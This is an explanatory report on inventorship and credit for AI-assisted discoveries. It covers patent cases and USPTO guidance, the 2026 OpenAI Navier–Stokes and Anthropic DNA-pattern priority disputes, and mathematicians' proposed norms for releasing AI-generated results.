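| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, 11 June 2024 | Only a human can be an inventor, but applicants can and must name one even if they used AI |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, 30 January 2025 | The Patent Act protects only inventions made by humans |

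In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the judges of the US Federal Circuit saw no need to consider what invention is or whether a machine can do it. They relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that "individual" in a statute ordinarily means a human being, and on Congress's use of "himself or herself", not "itself", in the Patent Act. Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative and said it had no basis in the Act. They did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance.

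In Britain, Thaler also argued that he should own DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf under a rule of property law called accession. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), saying that an invention isn't tangible property like a calf and that the argument wrongly assumed DABUS could be an inventor. The court added that the case didn't concern whether inventions made autonomously by AI should be patentable.

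In both countries, officials had accepted Thaler's statement that DABUS made the inventions without human help, so the courts never decided whether this was true. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) notes that Australia's High Court took a different approach to such statements. One Australian judge had ruled for Thaler in 2021, but five appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (Bosse, 2025) reports that Thaler later tried to retreat from his claim about DABUS and failed.

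German judges were more willing to examine the claim that DABUS had created the invention. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice found that no known system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence, so an applicant can always name a human inventor. Thaler had submitted several versions of the application. The court rejected the ones that named DABUS or nobody as the inventor, and one that named Thaler but stated in the description that DABUS had created the invention. It accepted a version that named Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The note had no legal effect, but it recorded DABUS's role.

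In 2021, South Africa became the first country to grant Thaler a patent, according to Asia IP's *AIPPI 2024* (2024). The grant carries little weight because South Africa's patent office mainly checks that an application is complete. It doesn't normally examine whether the invention is new, and no court there considered whether a machine can be an inventor.

Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, making the 2025 judgment against him binding, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre. The US Supreme Court refused to hear his patent case in 2023. In March 2026 it also refused to hear his parallel case about copyright in a picture, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

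### How much must a person contribute?

Few applicants name an AI system as the inventor, as Thaler did. The rest name people, and the question is whether those people contributed enough to count as inventors. American courts decide this by asking who conceived the invention, meaning who formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". According to the case law that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) cites, a "general goal or research plan" isn't enough. The inventor needs a particular solution, clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. Carrying it out, for instance by making a molecule, is called reduction to practice.

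When several people work together, each must pass a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about an artificial eye lens. Each person must do all of the following:

1. Contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice.
2. Make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention.
3. Do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

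The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024) applied these factors even to one person working alone with an AI system. Officials reasoned that a person who shares the work with a machine must contribute significantly, just as a person who shares it with other people must. Applicants had to cancel or amend any patent claim to which no human had contributed significantly.

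The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, withdrew all of this. The office now reasons that an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. When one person works with AI, it therefore asks only whether that person conceived the invention. The Pannu factors still apply when two or more people are involved. The office classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even though they may "provide services and generate ideas".

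The 2025 guidance could be stricter or more lenient than the 2024 version, depending on how it is read. In 2024 a lone inventor had to contribute significantly to the idea. The 2025 test requires that person to have conceived all of it, which is stricter if taken literally. But if an idea from a tool counts as the user's own once the user understands and adopts it, almost anyone can pass. *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a law firm comparison on Mondaq, takes the lenient view and suggests that a researcher who generates a new compound with AI and selects it for further study could now be an inventor.

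### A chemist and 50 molecules

Suppose a chemist asks a general-purpose model for molecules that bind to a certain protein. The model returns 50 complete structures. The chemist makes all of them by standard methods, tests them, and finds that molecule 17 binds best. The chemist then applies for a patent whose only claim covers molecule 17 exactly as the model designed it.

Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist had a weak case for being an inventor. Giving a problem to an AI system didn't make someone an inventor, though a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution might. Neither making the molecule nor recognising that it was useful was enough by itself, especially if its value would have been apparent to anyone with ordinary skill. The second Pannu factor also counted against the chemist, because the claim covers only a structure and the model supplied all of it. The third factor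 fits this situation badly because there are no "real inventors" for the chemist to explain things to. The chemist's strongest argument was that the guidance sometimes allowed a successful experiment on an AI system's output to count as a significant contribution.

The USPTO had published a similar case, *Example 2*, with the 2024 guidance. In it, researchers use a prediction model to rank about 20,000 known compounds as possible treatments for prostate cancer. Two of them then change the structure of the best one to make it more selective, and they are the inventors. The data scientist who trained the model for general use isn't an inventor, nor is the colleague who ran it on the compounds. In another version, two researchers claim a molecule that a model designed, without changing it. They are inventors because they built and trained the model for this specific problem. The chemist with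 50 molecules fits neither case, because the chemist didn't change the molecule or build the model.

Under the 2025 guidance, there are two plausible answers:

- **The chemist is the inventor.** The model is a tool, and inventors have always been free to take ideas from books and advisers. By the time of the application, the chemist knows the structure of molecule 17, how to make it and what it does. No other person has this complete idea.
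- **Nobody is.** Before reading the output, the chemist had only a goal, which was to find something that binds to the protein. The particular solution came from the model. Reading a finished answer and understanding it isn't the same as conceiving it.

The USPTO's officials didn't choose between these answers, and courts haven't yet ruled on their approach. Cases about chemical compounds don't settle the question either. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* (2026), by three patent practitioners, cites *Oka v. Youssefyeh*, which requires an inventor to have both the compound's structure and a workable way of making it. A chemist who devised a difficult synthesis would therefore have supplied an essential part of the conception. But the chemist here used standard methods, which a model could also have suggested.

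Some inventions complicate this further because people can conceive them only by making them. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry and biology, a scientist may have no good reason to expect success until an experiment works. Courts then treat conception and reduction to practice as simultaneous. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), a scientist hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size, but the court held that this hope wasn't conception. But if the inventor already has a definite idea, an experiment that only confirms it isn't part of the conception.

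This doctrine could help the chemist if the model's suggestions were mostly guesses. If only molecule 17 binds, the chemist arguably formed the definite idea of a working molecule in the laboratory. If 45 of the 50 bind, the experiments look more like confirmation of what the model had already predicted. The chemist's claim to be the inventor therefore gets weaker as the model gets better, even though the chemist does the same work.

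| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested the 50 molecules and claimed one unchanged | Doubtful, unless the testing was a significant contribution | Unclear |
| Redesigned the best molecule before claiming it | Inventor | Probably the inventor |
| Built or trained the model for this protein | Possibly the inventor | Unclear, since the chemist didn't have the structure in mind |
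| Only owned the model | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |

The Pannu factors apply again when a second person is involved, but they determine which people share in a conception and are little help when the model supplied the whole idea. The practitioners writing for Bloomberg Government also object that the 2025 guidance ignores how collaborative drug discovery is and how kinds of AI model differ. They argue that someone who understands and runs a generative model may be a joint inventor of the molecules it designs, but that this is less likely when a model only predicts the properties of known molecules.

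### Overstating the human part, or staying silent

If nobody conceived molecule 17, a US patent on it would be invalid. An applicant who thinks this might be true has a reason to describe the chemist's part generously. The patent office is unlikely to object, because it generally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. Germany's patent office doesn't normally check either. A person who believes they are the real inventor can challenge the name there, but an AI system can't.

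Some rules do favor disclosure. Applicants must tell the USPTO about known facts that would make a claim unpatentable, and the 2024 guidance said these could include evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. The USPTO withdrew that guidance, but the general duty comes from a regulation that remains in force. Under both versions of the guidance, an applicant who says that the model did everything still risks losing the patent, while one who says less will probably get it.

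The patent may not survive a lawsuit, however. Journals almost never find out how authors used AI, but a company accused of infringing a valuable patent has a strong motive to find out how the inventor used it, and can demand the chemist's prompts and question the chemist under oath. The law firm Nixon Peabody expects defences based on AI use to become common, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The USPTO's guidance doesn't bind judges. From *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the firm infers that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including claims that people did conceive.

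Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should treat doubt about who made an invention as a separate risk and adjust the price for it. Suppose a patent would be worth $100 million if valid. If there are no other risks, a buyer who sees a 20 percent chance that a court will find no human inventor should pay at most $80 million.

Better records would reduce this risk. Nixon Peabody advises companies to ask inventors whether they used AI and to keep the prompts. If a scientist gives a model genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes that meet set conditions, the scientist can show that the model was following instructions. A scientist who asks for every possible treatment in a set of cancer data needs evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

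There is little evidence about what drug developers record. Practitioners who advise life science companies write in Bloomberg Government that scientists routinely document experiments and data analysis, but generally aren't trained to record their thoughts, their computer workflows or the ideas they put into an AI system. This is the practitioners' impression, not a survey finding. It is plausible because nobody used to need a record of when a chemist first thought of something that a computer had just displayed. The new advice could produce misleading records if scientists learn to write prompts that will look inventive in court.

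When an invention has no clear human inventor, Nixon Peabody suggests either having people improve it until it supports a patent application or keeping it secret. Secrecy can work well for a manufacturing process but works badly for a drug, because competitors can usually learn a medicine's structure once it is on sale. A company that can't patent a new drug may therefore decline to develop it. Even without a patent, US regulators stop competitors from relying on a new small-molecule drug's trial data for five years, but this is much less protection than a patent can offer.

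### Should the law change?

The best argument for allowing patents on inventions that no person conceived is that patents also pay for the work that comes after the idea. Trials of a new drug can take a decade and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whether a person or an AI designed the molecule. Denying a patent because of how the molecule was found could leave patients without a useful medicine. Allowing these patents would also make patent records more accurate about what people and machines had done, because applicants would no longer risk losing a patent by disclosing that an AI conceived the invention.

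On the other side, USPTO officials argued in 2024 that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity, and that requiring a human contribution avoids "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". A machine works without the promise of a monopoly. If AI makes ideas for molecules easy to generate, the public gets less in return for each monopoly, and a company with enough computing power could try to claim thousands of structures that other researchers might want to use. Other patent rules would limit this, since applicants must show that an invention is useful and explain how to make it.

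Legislators would also have to decide who should own the patent, such as the user who wrote the prompt, the company that developed the model or the owner of the computer it runs on. Under current US practice, a human inventor can assign the patent to any of them by contract, but an AI system has no rights to assign.

Japan may be closest to addressing these questions. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) reports that the country's Intellectual Property High Court said the legislature should settle them, and that the government published a new intellectual property programme later in 2025.

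Listing the AI system as the inventor, as Thaler wanted, seems the least useful reform. It would make the record more accurate, but the German solution of naming a person and noting the AI system's role already provides much of that accuracy. There is a better case for letting applicants admit that nobody conceived the invention and still receive some protection, perhaps for a shorter time, in return for testing and disclosing it. The benefit would depend on how many good molecules companies are abandoning because of the current rules, which nobody seems to have measured.

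The patent on molecule 17 might fail even under a generous inventorship rule, because an invention must also not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. German judges noted that this depends on whether existing knowledge pointed to the solution, not on how the inventor reached it. They left open whether using AI could rule out a patent on this ground. If any competent chemist could get the same 50 structures by asking a widely available model, a court might decide that molecule 17 was obvious, in which case nobody could patent it.

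## Who was first when an AI company reaches the result?

Scientists settle among themselves who was first to a result, mostly from publication dates. When two groups publish close together, they also ask whether each worked independently. Two disputes about whether the work was independent arose in September 2026. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour about two mathematicians who had been putting their drafts into its coding tool, Codex. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a pattern in DNA that a researcher in Copenhagen says his team had already found and had discussed with Anthropic's model, Claude.

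### A method few people were using

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force never blows up. Versions C and D require an example of a flow that does blow up, and they allow a smooth outside force.

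Scientific American reports that most experts left the force out because they assumed it made no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, thought it might help them find a blowup. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Martínez-Zoroa developed the techniques in a 2021 doctoral thesis under Córdoba, while most of the field was looking for blowups with computer simulations. By 2023 the two had proved that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, blows up under a rough force.

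Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains the method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). It adds one layer after another to a flow. Each layer varies over shorter distances than the last and makes the flow more extreme as the blowup approaches. Each also needs a little extra outside force, and the hard part is keeping these forces so small that their infinite sum is still smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's sum was too rough for the Clay problem.

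About a year before the dispute, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, took up the method together. Buckmaster says they collaborated privately and that neither employer was officially involved. With a lot of help from Claude and Codex, they found a variant that gives a smooth force for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations. OpenAI's agents then found a blowup with a smooth force for Navier–Stokes itself.

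### From rumour to announcement

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. Buckmaster gave his in a public statement, which Quanta and Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describe. The dates in the two accounts are consistent.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Whose account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
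| 22 August | Lean accepts the proof, and they start turning it into something readable | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumour is probably about him and Alpöge | Buckmaster |
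| 5 September | A group of about 10,000 agents finishes the Navier–Stokes proof, some 88 hours after the first agents started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, finishes checking the proof in Lean, and OpenAI talks to Buckmaster | Both |
| 7 September | Just before midnight, Buckmaster and Alpöge release their three results | Public |
| 8 September | Twelve hours later, OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof | Public |

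OpenAI staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, along with some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler proof and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. So people chose the targets and steered the search, although the agents found the argument. Buckmaster says OpenAI staff first told him that they had only given the model the problem statement, and that he learned the rest during the calls on 6 September.

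In November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes without an outside force. They had again used AI heavily, and the proof had a Lean version. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force.

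| Blowup result | First to announce it |
| --- | --- |
| Euler, rough force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 |
| Euler, smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September 2026 |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November 2026 |

Priority is fairly clear from the dates alone, and nobody seriously contests it. OpenAI says outright that Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force.

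The November result also settles the prize problem, since zero counts as a smooth force. OpenAI's run therefore brought the answer forward by about ten weeks, or by more if its publication helped the other two. However, their proof seems to owe less to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tao says it starts from an approximate solution that a computer finds numerically, then corrects it to an exact one. That sounds closer to the simulation-based approach most of the field had preferred.

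### What OpenAI knew

Both sides accept that OpenAI started because of a rumour. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about how much the rumour revealed. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, and still believed on 6 September that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster suspects that more information reached OpenAI. When OpenAI told him its proof used a smooth force, he saw "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He doesn't think a model given only the problem statement would arrive at it within days.

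OpenAI has a reasonable answer to this. Versions C and D are in the official problem, and OpenAI says it routinely gave them to separate groups of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But if Buckmaster sent his email as he says, at least one person at OpenAI had the two names two days before the agents finished. The name of a specialist in fluid equations would have been a hint about which prize problem to concentrate on. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the agents had succeeded with Euler.

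People at OpenAI have described the overlap in different ways. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covered a press briefing in which Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said its agents had solved Euler by totally different means but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the two mathematicians'. These statements are compatible if Altman was referring to Euler.

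No outsider can establish what the rumour contained by the time it reached the people writing the prompts. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts. Buckmaster says he saw one and learned that Codex had written it. He has called for an independent investigation.

### Could the drafts have helped the model?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had accessed those sessions or been trained on them. He says the company told him the model didn't look up user data but gave him no answer about training.

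OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release. The company thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

Three days later, OpenAI issued a stronger denial. A spokesperson told Australia's ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training, according to a Mastodon post by the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026). The mathematician asked why the denial covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now categorically deny something it couldn't rule out before.

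Those two months include the August breakthrough, so if the denial is right, the drafts of the Euler proof never reached the model. The denial doesn't cover the earlier part of the year, when the pair were working through the literature and improving existing results. A model could have learned from those sessions that the forced route was promising, but it could also have learned this from the published papers.

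OpenAI's general rules don't settle whether it used Buckmaster's data. According to Axios, OpenAI by default doesn't train on what enterprise customers type, but people with personal accounts have to opt out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the rule for personal accounts also covers Codex. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone. No public evidence shows that it did, and OpenAI holds the records that might show it.

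### The argument over authorship

By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered him two options on 6 September. In the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would also write the Navier–Stokes paper, acknowledging that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He alleges that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge off the author list and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. He also claims that Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster said he might go public.

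Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it used the talks to offer to release the results together and recognise the two mathematicians' priority. That offer makes more sense if, as the company says, it went into the talks believing the mathematicians had solved Navier–Stokes too. People who weren't on the calls can't tell which account is right.

If Buckmaster's account is accurate, the second option would have made him the human author that journals require for an AI system's work, on a historic paper whose proof he hadn't seen. He would have received credit for a theorem he hadn't proved, while his collaborator would have received none because of where the collaborator worked. Buckmaster turned down both options.

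### A DNA pattern in Copenhagen and San Francisco

Much less is on the public record about the second dispute. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that on 23 September Anthropic announced a molecular biology laboratory it had set up earlier in the year. Claude agents there read the literature and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test experimentally. In what Anthropic called the laboratory's first discovery, 950 agents working for 21 hours found a repeating pattern in the DNA around an enzyme biologists already knew. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, says the pattern is in the genetic code of viruses. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before, and likened it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

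Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times. Anthropic denies that its finding came from those conversations.

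Mestre's complaint raises the questions of whether the team had the pattern first and whether its conversations with Claude influenced the agents. Dated laboratory records or the Claude transcripts could show that the team was first, but only Anthropic's records could show whether there was any influence. The team may well have been first without influencing the agents, because biologists all over the world search the same kinds of sequence data. If the team hadn't published, a strict priority rule would still give Anthropic the credit, however long the team had known.

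Other biologists objected that Anthropic hadn't discovered very much. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The history of CRISPR supports this. Researchers in Japan noticed the repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but experiments confirmed only in 2007 that the repeats are part of an immune system against viruses. In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Charpentier and Doudna, not to the researchers who first noticed the repeats.

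By that comparison, Anthropic's agents had got as far as researchers had in 1987. Searching millions of sequences for something worth testing is useful, and 21 hours is very fast. But if spotting the pattern is the easy part, neither Anthropic nor Mestre's team deserves much credit for spotting it first. Most of the credit should go to whoever finds out what the pattern does.

### Knowing that an answer exists

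The rumour made success look more likely, though OpenAI says it provided neither a proof nor a method. OpenAI representatives said a similar run would cost a customer about $15 million. Suppose a company would value a famous proof at $40 million. If it thinks its agents have a 20 percent chance of finding one, an attempt is worth $8 million on average, less than the run would cost, so the company should not try. If a rumour raises the chance to 50 percent, the attempt is worth $20 million and the company should go ahead.

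Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a post on a software blog, compares this with computer security, where anyone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can now set agents to find it. Knowing that something is possible has long been valuable, as the estimate about the transistor suggests. But the Navier–Stokes rumour was false, since Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved any of the prize problems.

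The biggest change is how quickly a rival can act. When rivals needed months to catch up, an author could spend a few weeks writing carefully with little risk of being overtaken. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof on 22 August but published 16 days later, because they wanted people to be able to read it. OpenAI's agents needed about 105 hours to prove a harder theorem and check it in Lean, so a rival could have completed a similar run in less than a third of those 16 days. In the end Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers early, and Buckmaster apologised that one of them was "AI slop".

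Researchers could respond by sharing less before they publish. Tao, quoted by Live Science, warned that incentives may now favour "no longer sharing any promising research directions". Researchers would still earn priority by publishing, but it would become riskier to discuss ideas in talks, seminars and conversations with colleagues, where a good deal of mathematics happens.

Another response is to publish the Lean file immediately and explain it later. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow has observed that Lean proofs now serve as time stamps in priority disputes, as reported in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026). Buckmaster had decided against rushing out a Lean file because he wanted people to read a normal mathematical argument first. A Lean file also gives rivals the whole proof, which they could extend to the next problem.

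A sealed claim would avoid that. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the law of springs as an anagram and revealed the answer two years later. A mathematician today could post a cryptographic hash of a file, which would prove that the file existed by that date without revealing its contents. But anyone who announced which problem the file solved would tell rivals that an answer exists, and OpenAI started its run on weaker evidence than that.

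### Unpublished work in a company's hands

Scientists have always shown unfinished work to people who could beat them to a result. A referee can steal an idea, but referees promise confidentiality, see a few papers a year and have limited time to exploit them. An AI company may hold drafts from thousands of research groups and can put 10,000 agents on a problem. Axios asks whether the companies are now competing with their own customers.

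De-identifying the data does little to protect the idea in a mathematician's draft, because the idea is still there after the name is removed. Removing the name from a medical record helps the patient because what needs to stay secret is whose record it is.

Other mathematicians share Buckmaster's worry. Torres reports that Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe their ChatGPT sessions about Mikhail Gromov's question on infinite groups contributed to a proof that OpenAI announced in August. Torres's source is a LinkedIn post about Thom's account, so the details may be unreliable.

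A company that has done nothing wrong is also in a difficult position, because to clear itself completely it would have to show that particular drafts had no effect on a model trained on an enormous amount of text. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it couldn't do this, and critics quoted the admission against the company.

Coincidences will make the problem worse. Merton found that scientists often make the same discovery independently. Once most of a field uses the same few models, almost anyone an AI company beats to a result will have typed something relevant into one of them. Some of these people will be right to suspect that what they typed helped the company, but nobody without access to the company's records will know which ones.

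### Credit for the ideas underneath

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The main text of OpenAI's announcement names Navier, Stokes, Buckmaster and Alpöge, but not the two Madrid mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The 166-page proof does discuss their work, according to Popular AI. But OpenAI's post on X had 73 million views within five days, and far fewer people will have opened the proof. By contrast, in a paper on one of the simpler equations, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu present their goal as extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's result, and compare their work with it directly.

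Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were lucky that Buckmaster knew exactly where the idea came from and had strong reasons to say so publicly. For a less famous theorem, there might be nobody to identify the source. A person who borrows a method can usually remember where they read it, and an agent that looks up a paper during its work at least leaves a log. But if the model learned the method in training, there may be no record connecting the idea to a source, and the agent can present it as new without anyone noticing.

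Who gets the credit affects which methods researchers choose, as well as whether they are treated fairly. Kitcher argues that the priority rule is useful because it draws some researchers away from the method most others are using. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, for example, spent years on an approach that most of their field ignored. Much of the reward for taking that risk is the chance to finish the work, and OpenAI's agents finished it in four days. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta. If companies can routinely finish such work first, young mathematicians will have less reason to choose an unpopular method, unless their colleagues give whoever developed the method more credit than the priority rule does.

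## How should AI companies release and credit their results?

An AI company that posts a careless proof on its own website faces few of the consequences that a university mathematician would. A journal can reject the mathematician's proof, colleagues can ask awkward questions at a seminar, and the mathematician may struggle to get the next job. In 2026 mathematicians wrote several sets of norms for results released by AI companies, and on 6 October OpenAI tested those norms by releasing 722 manuscripts at once.

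### Three sets of norms

The broadest text is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global body, endorsed it. The declaration grew out of a 2025 workshop of about 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). It had 16 authors and more than 130 signatories on the day it appeared, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. By late August, more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

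The declaration says mathematicians expect specific people to take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness, and believe nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. It argues that AI threatens these values, partly because models produce convincing but wrong arguments and often fail to cite the human work they draw on. Sloman lists its main recommendations as disclosing AI use, peer-reviewing every paper, and giving universities legal help and public money so that they can keep up with companies.

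*AI and Mathematical Research*, by Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (version dated 15 September 2026), sets out nine principles. Andreas Thom is the mathematician who believes that his ChatGPT sessions contributed to a proof OpenAI announced in August. Two of the principles deal with unpublished research, and others call for clearer records of who contributed what, protection for researchers without permanent jobs, and fair access to AI tools. All three authors oppose blanket bans on AI, which they think would lead people to hide their use of it.

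The most detailed advice came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

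On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it gave no details. For its first task, which was urgent, the advisory group (AGMAI) used a web form to ask mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and received over 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, says its recommendations were supported by "a clear plurality of respondents" but gives no percentages. A plurality could be less than half. Respondents also volunteered, and the survey asked only about this one situation, while the recommendations apply to any company with powerful enough models. Many mathematicians cared enough to reply within about a week, but their answers can't establish that most of the profession agrees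 with the recommendations.

### What companies should do

AGMAI begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest of its advice is for companies that keep doing so.

If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual customs to apply. That person posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should:

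- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently
- have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction
- deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
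- formalise the proofs as far as possible, and say clearly which ones it hasn't formalised
- explain how the problems were chosen and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the results.

Existing non-profit institutions, not AGMAI or the companies, would decide who gets the money. In a Spanish review, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) mentions grants and conferences as possible uses.

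Companies are asked to report failures because readers can learn little about a model from its successes alone. Ten solved problems are much stronger evidence of ability if the company tried 12 than if it tried 1,000. Readers also need to know how the company picked the problems, since it could choose ones that looked easy for a machine.

The mathematician David Bessis asked the Inquirer what incentive anyone has to "sort out the mess" after a company announces a big proof. The requested money would provide one. At two weeks per manuscript, one expert would need about 28 years to read 722 manuscripts.

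### Where the norms differ

| | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI | Alfes and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may claim a result | Specific authors, who also take responsibility for it | A mathematician who fully understands it. Otherwise the company releases it and names the model | A published result isn't enough to establish authorship. Papers should show what people contributed |
| Must someone understand it first? | The argument must be open to independent verification | No, but the company must support efforts to understand it | It must be intelligible and verifiable, and people stay responsible for its correctness |
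| Earlier work | Models often fail to cite the work they draw on | Cite whoever introduced an idea, even if the model rediscovered it | Check earlier work carefully and acknowledge it |
| Unpublished work | Warns about data gathered under arrangements not made with AI in mind | Document how AI came to be used on each problem | No use beyond the requested service without informed consent |

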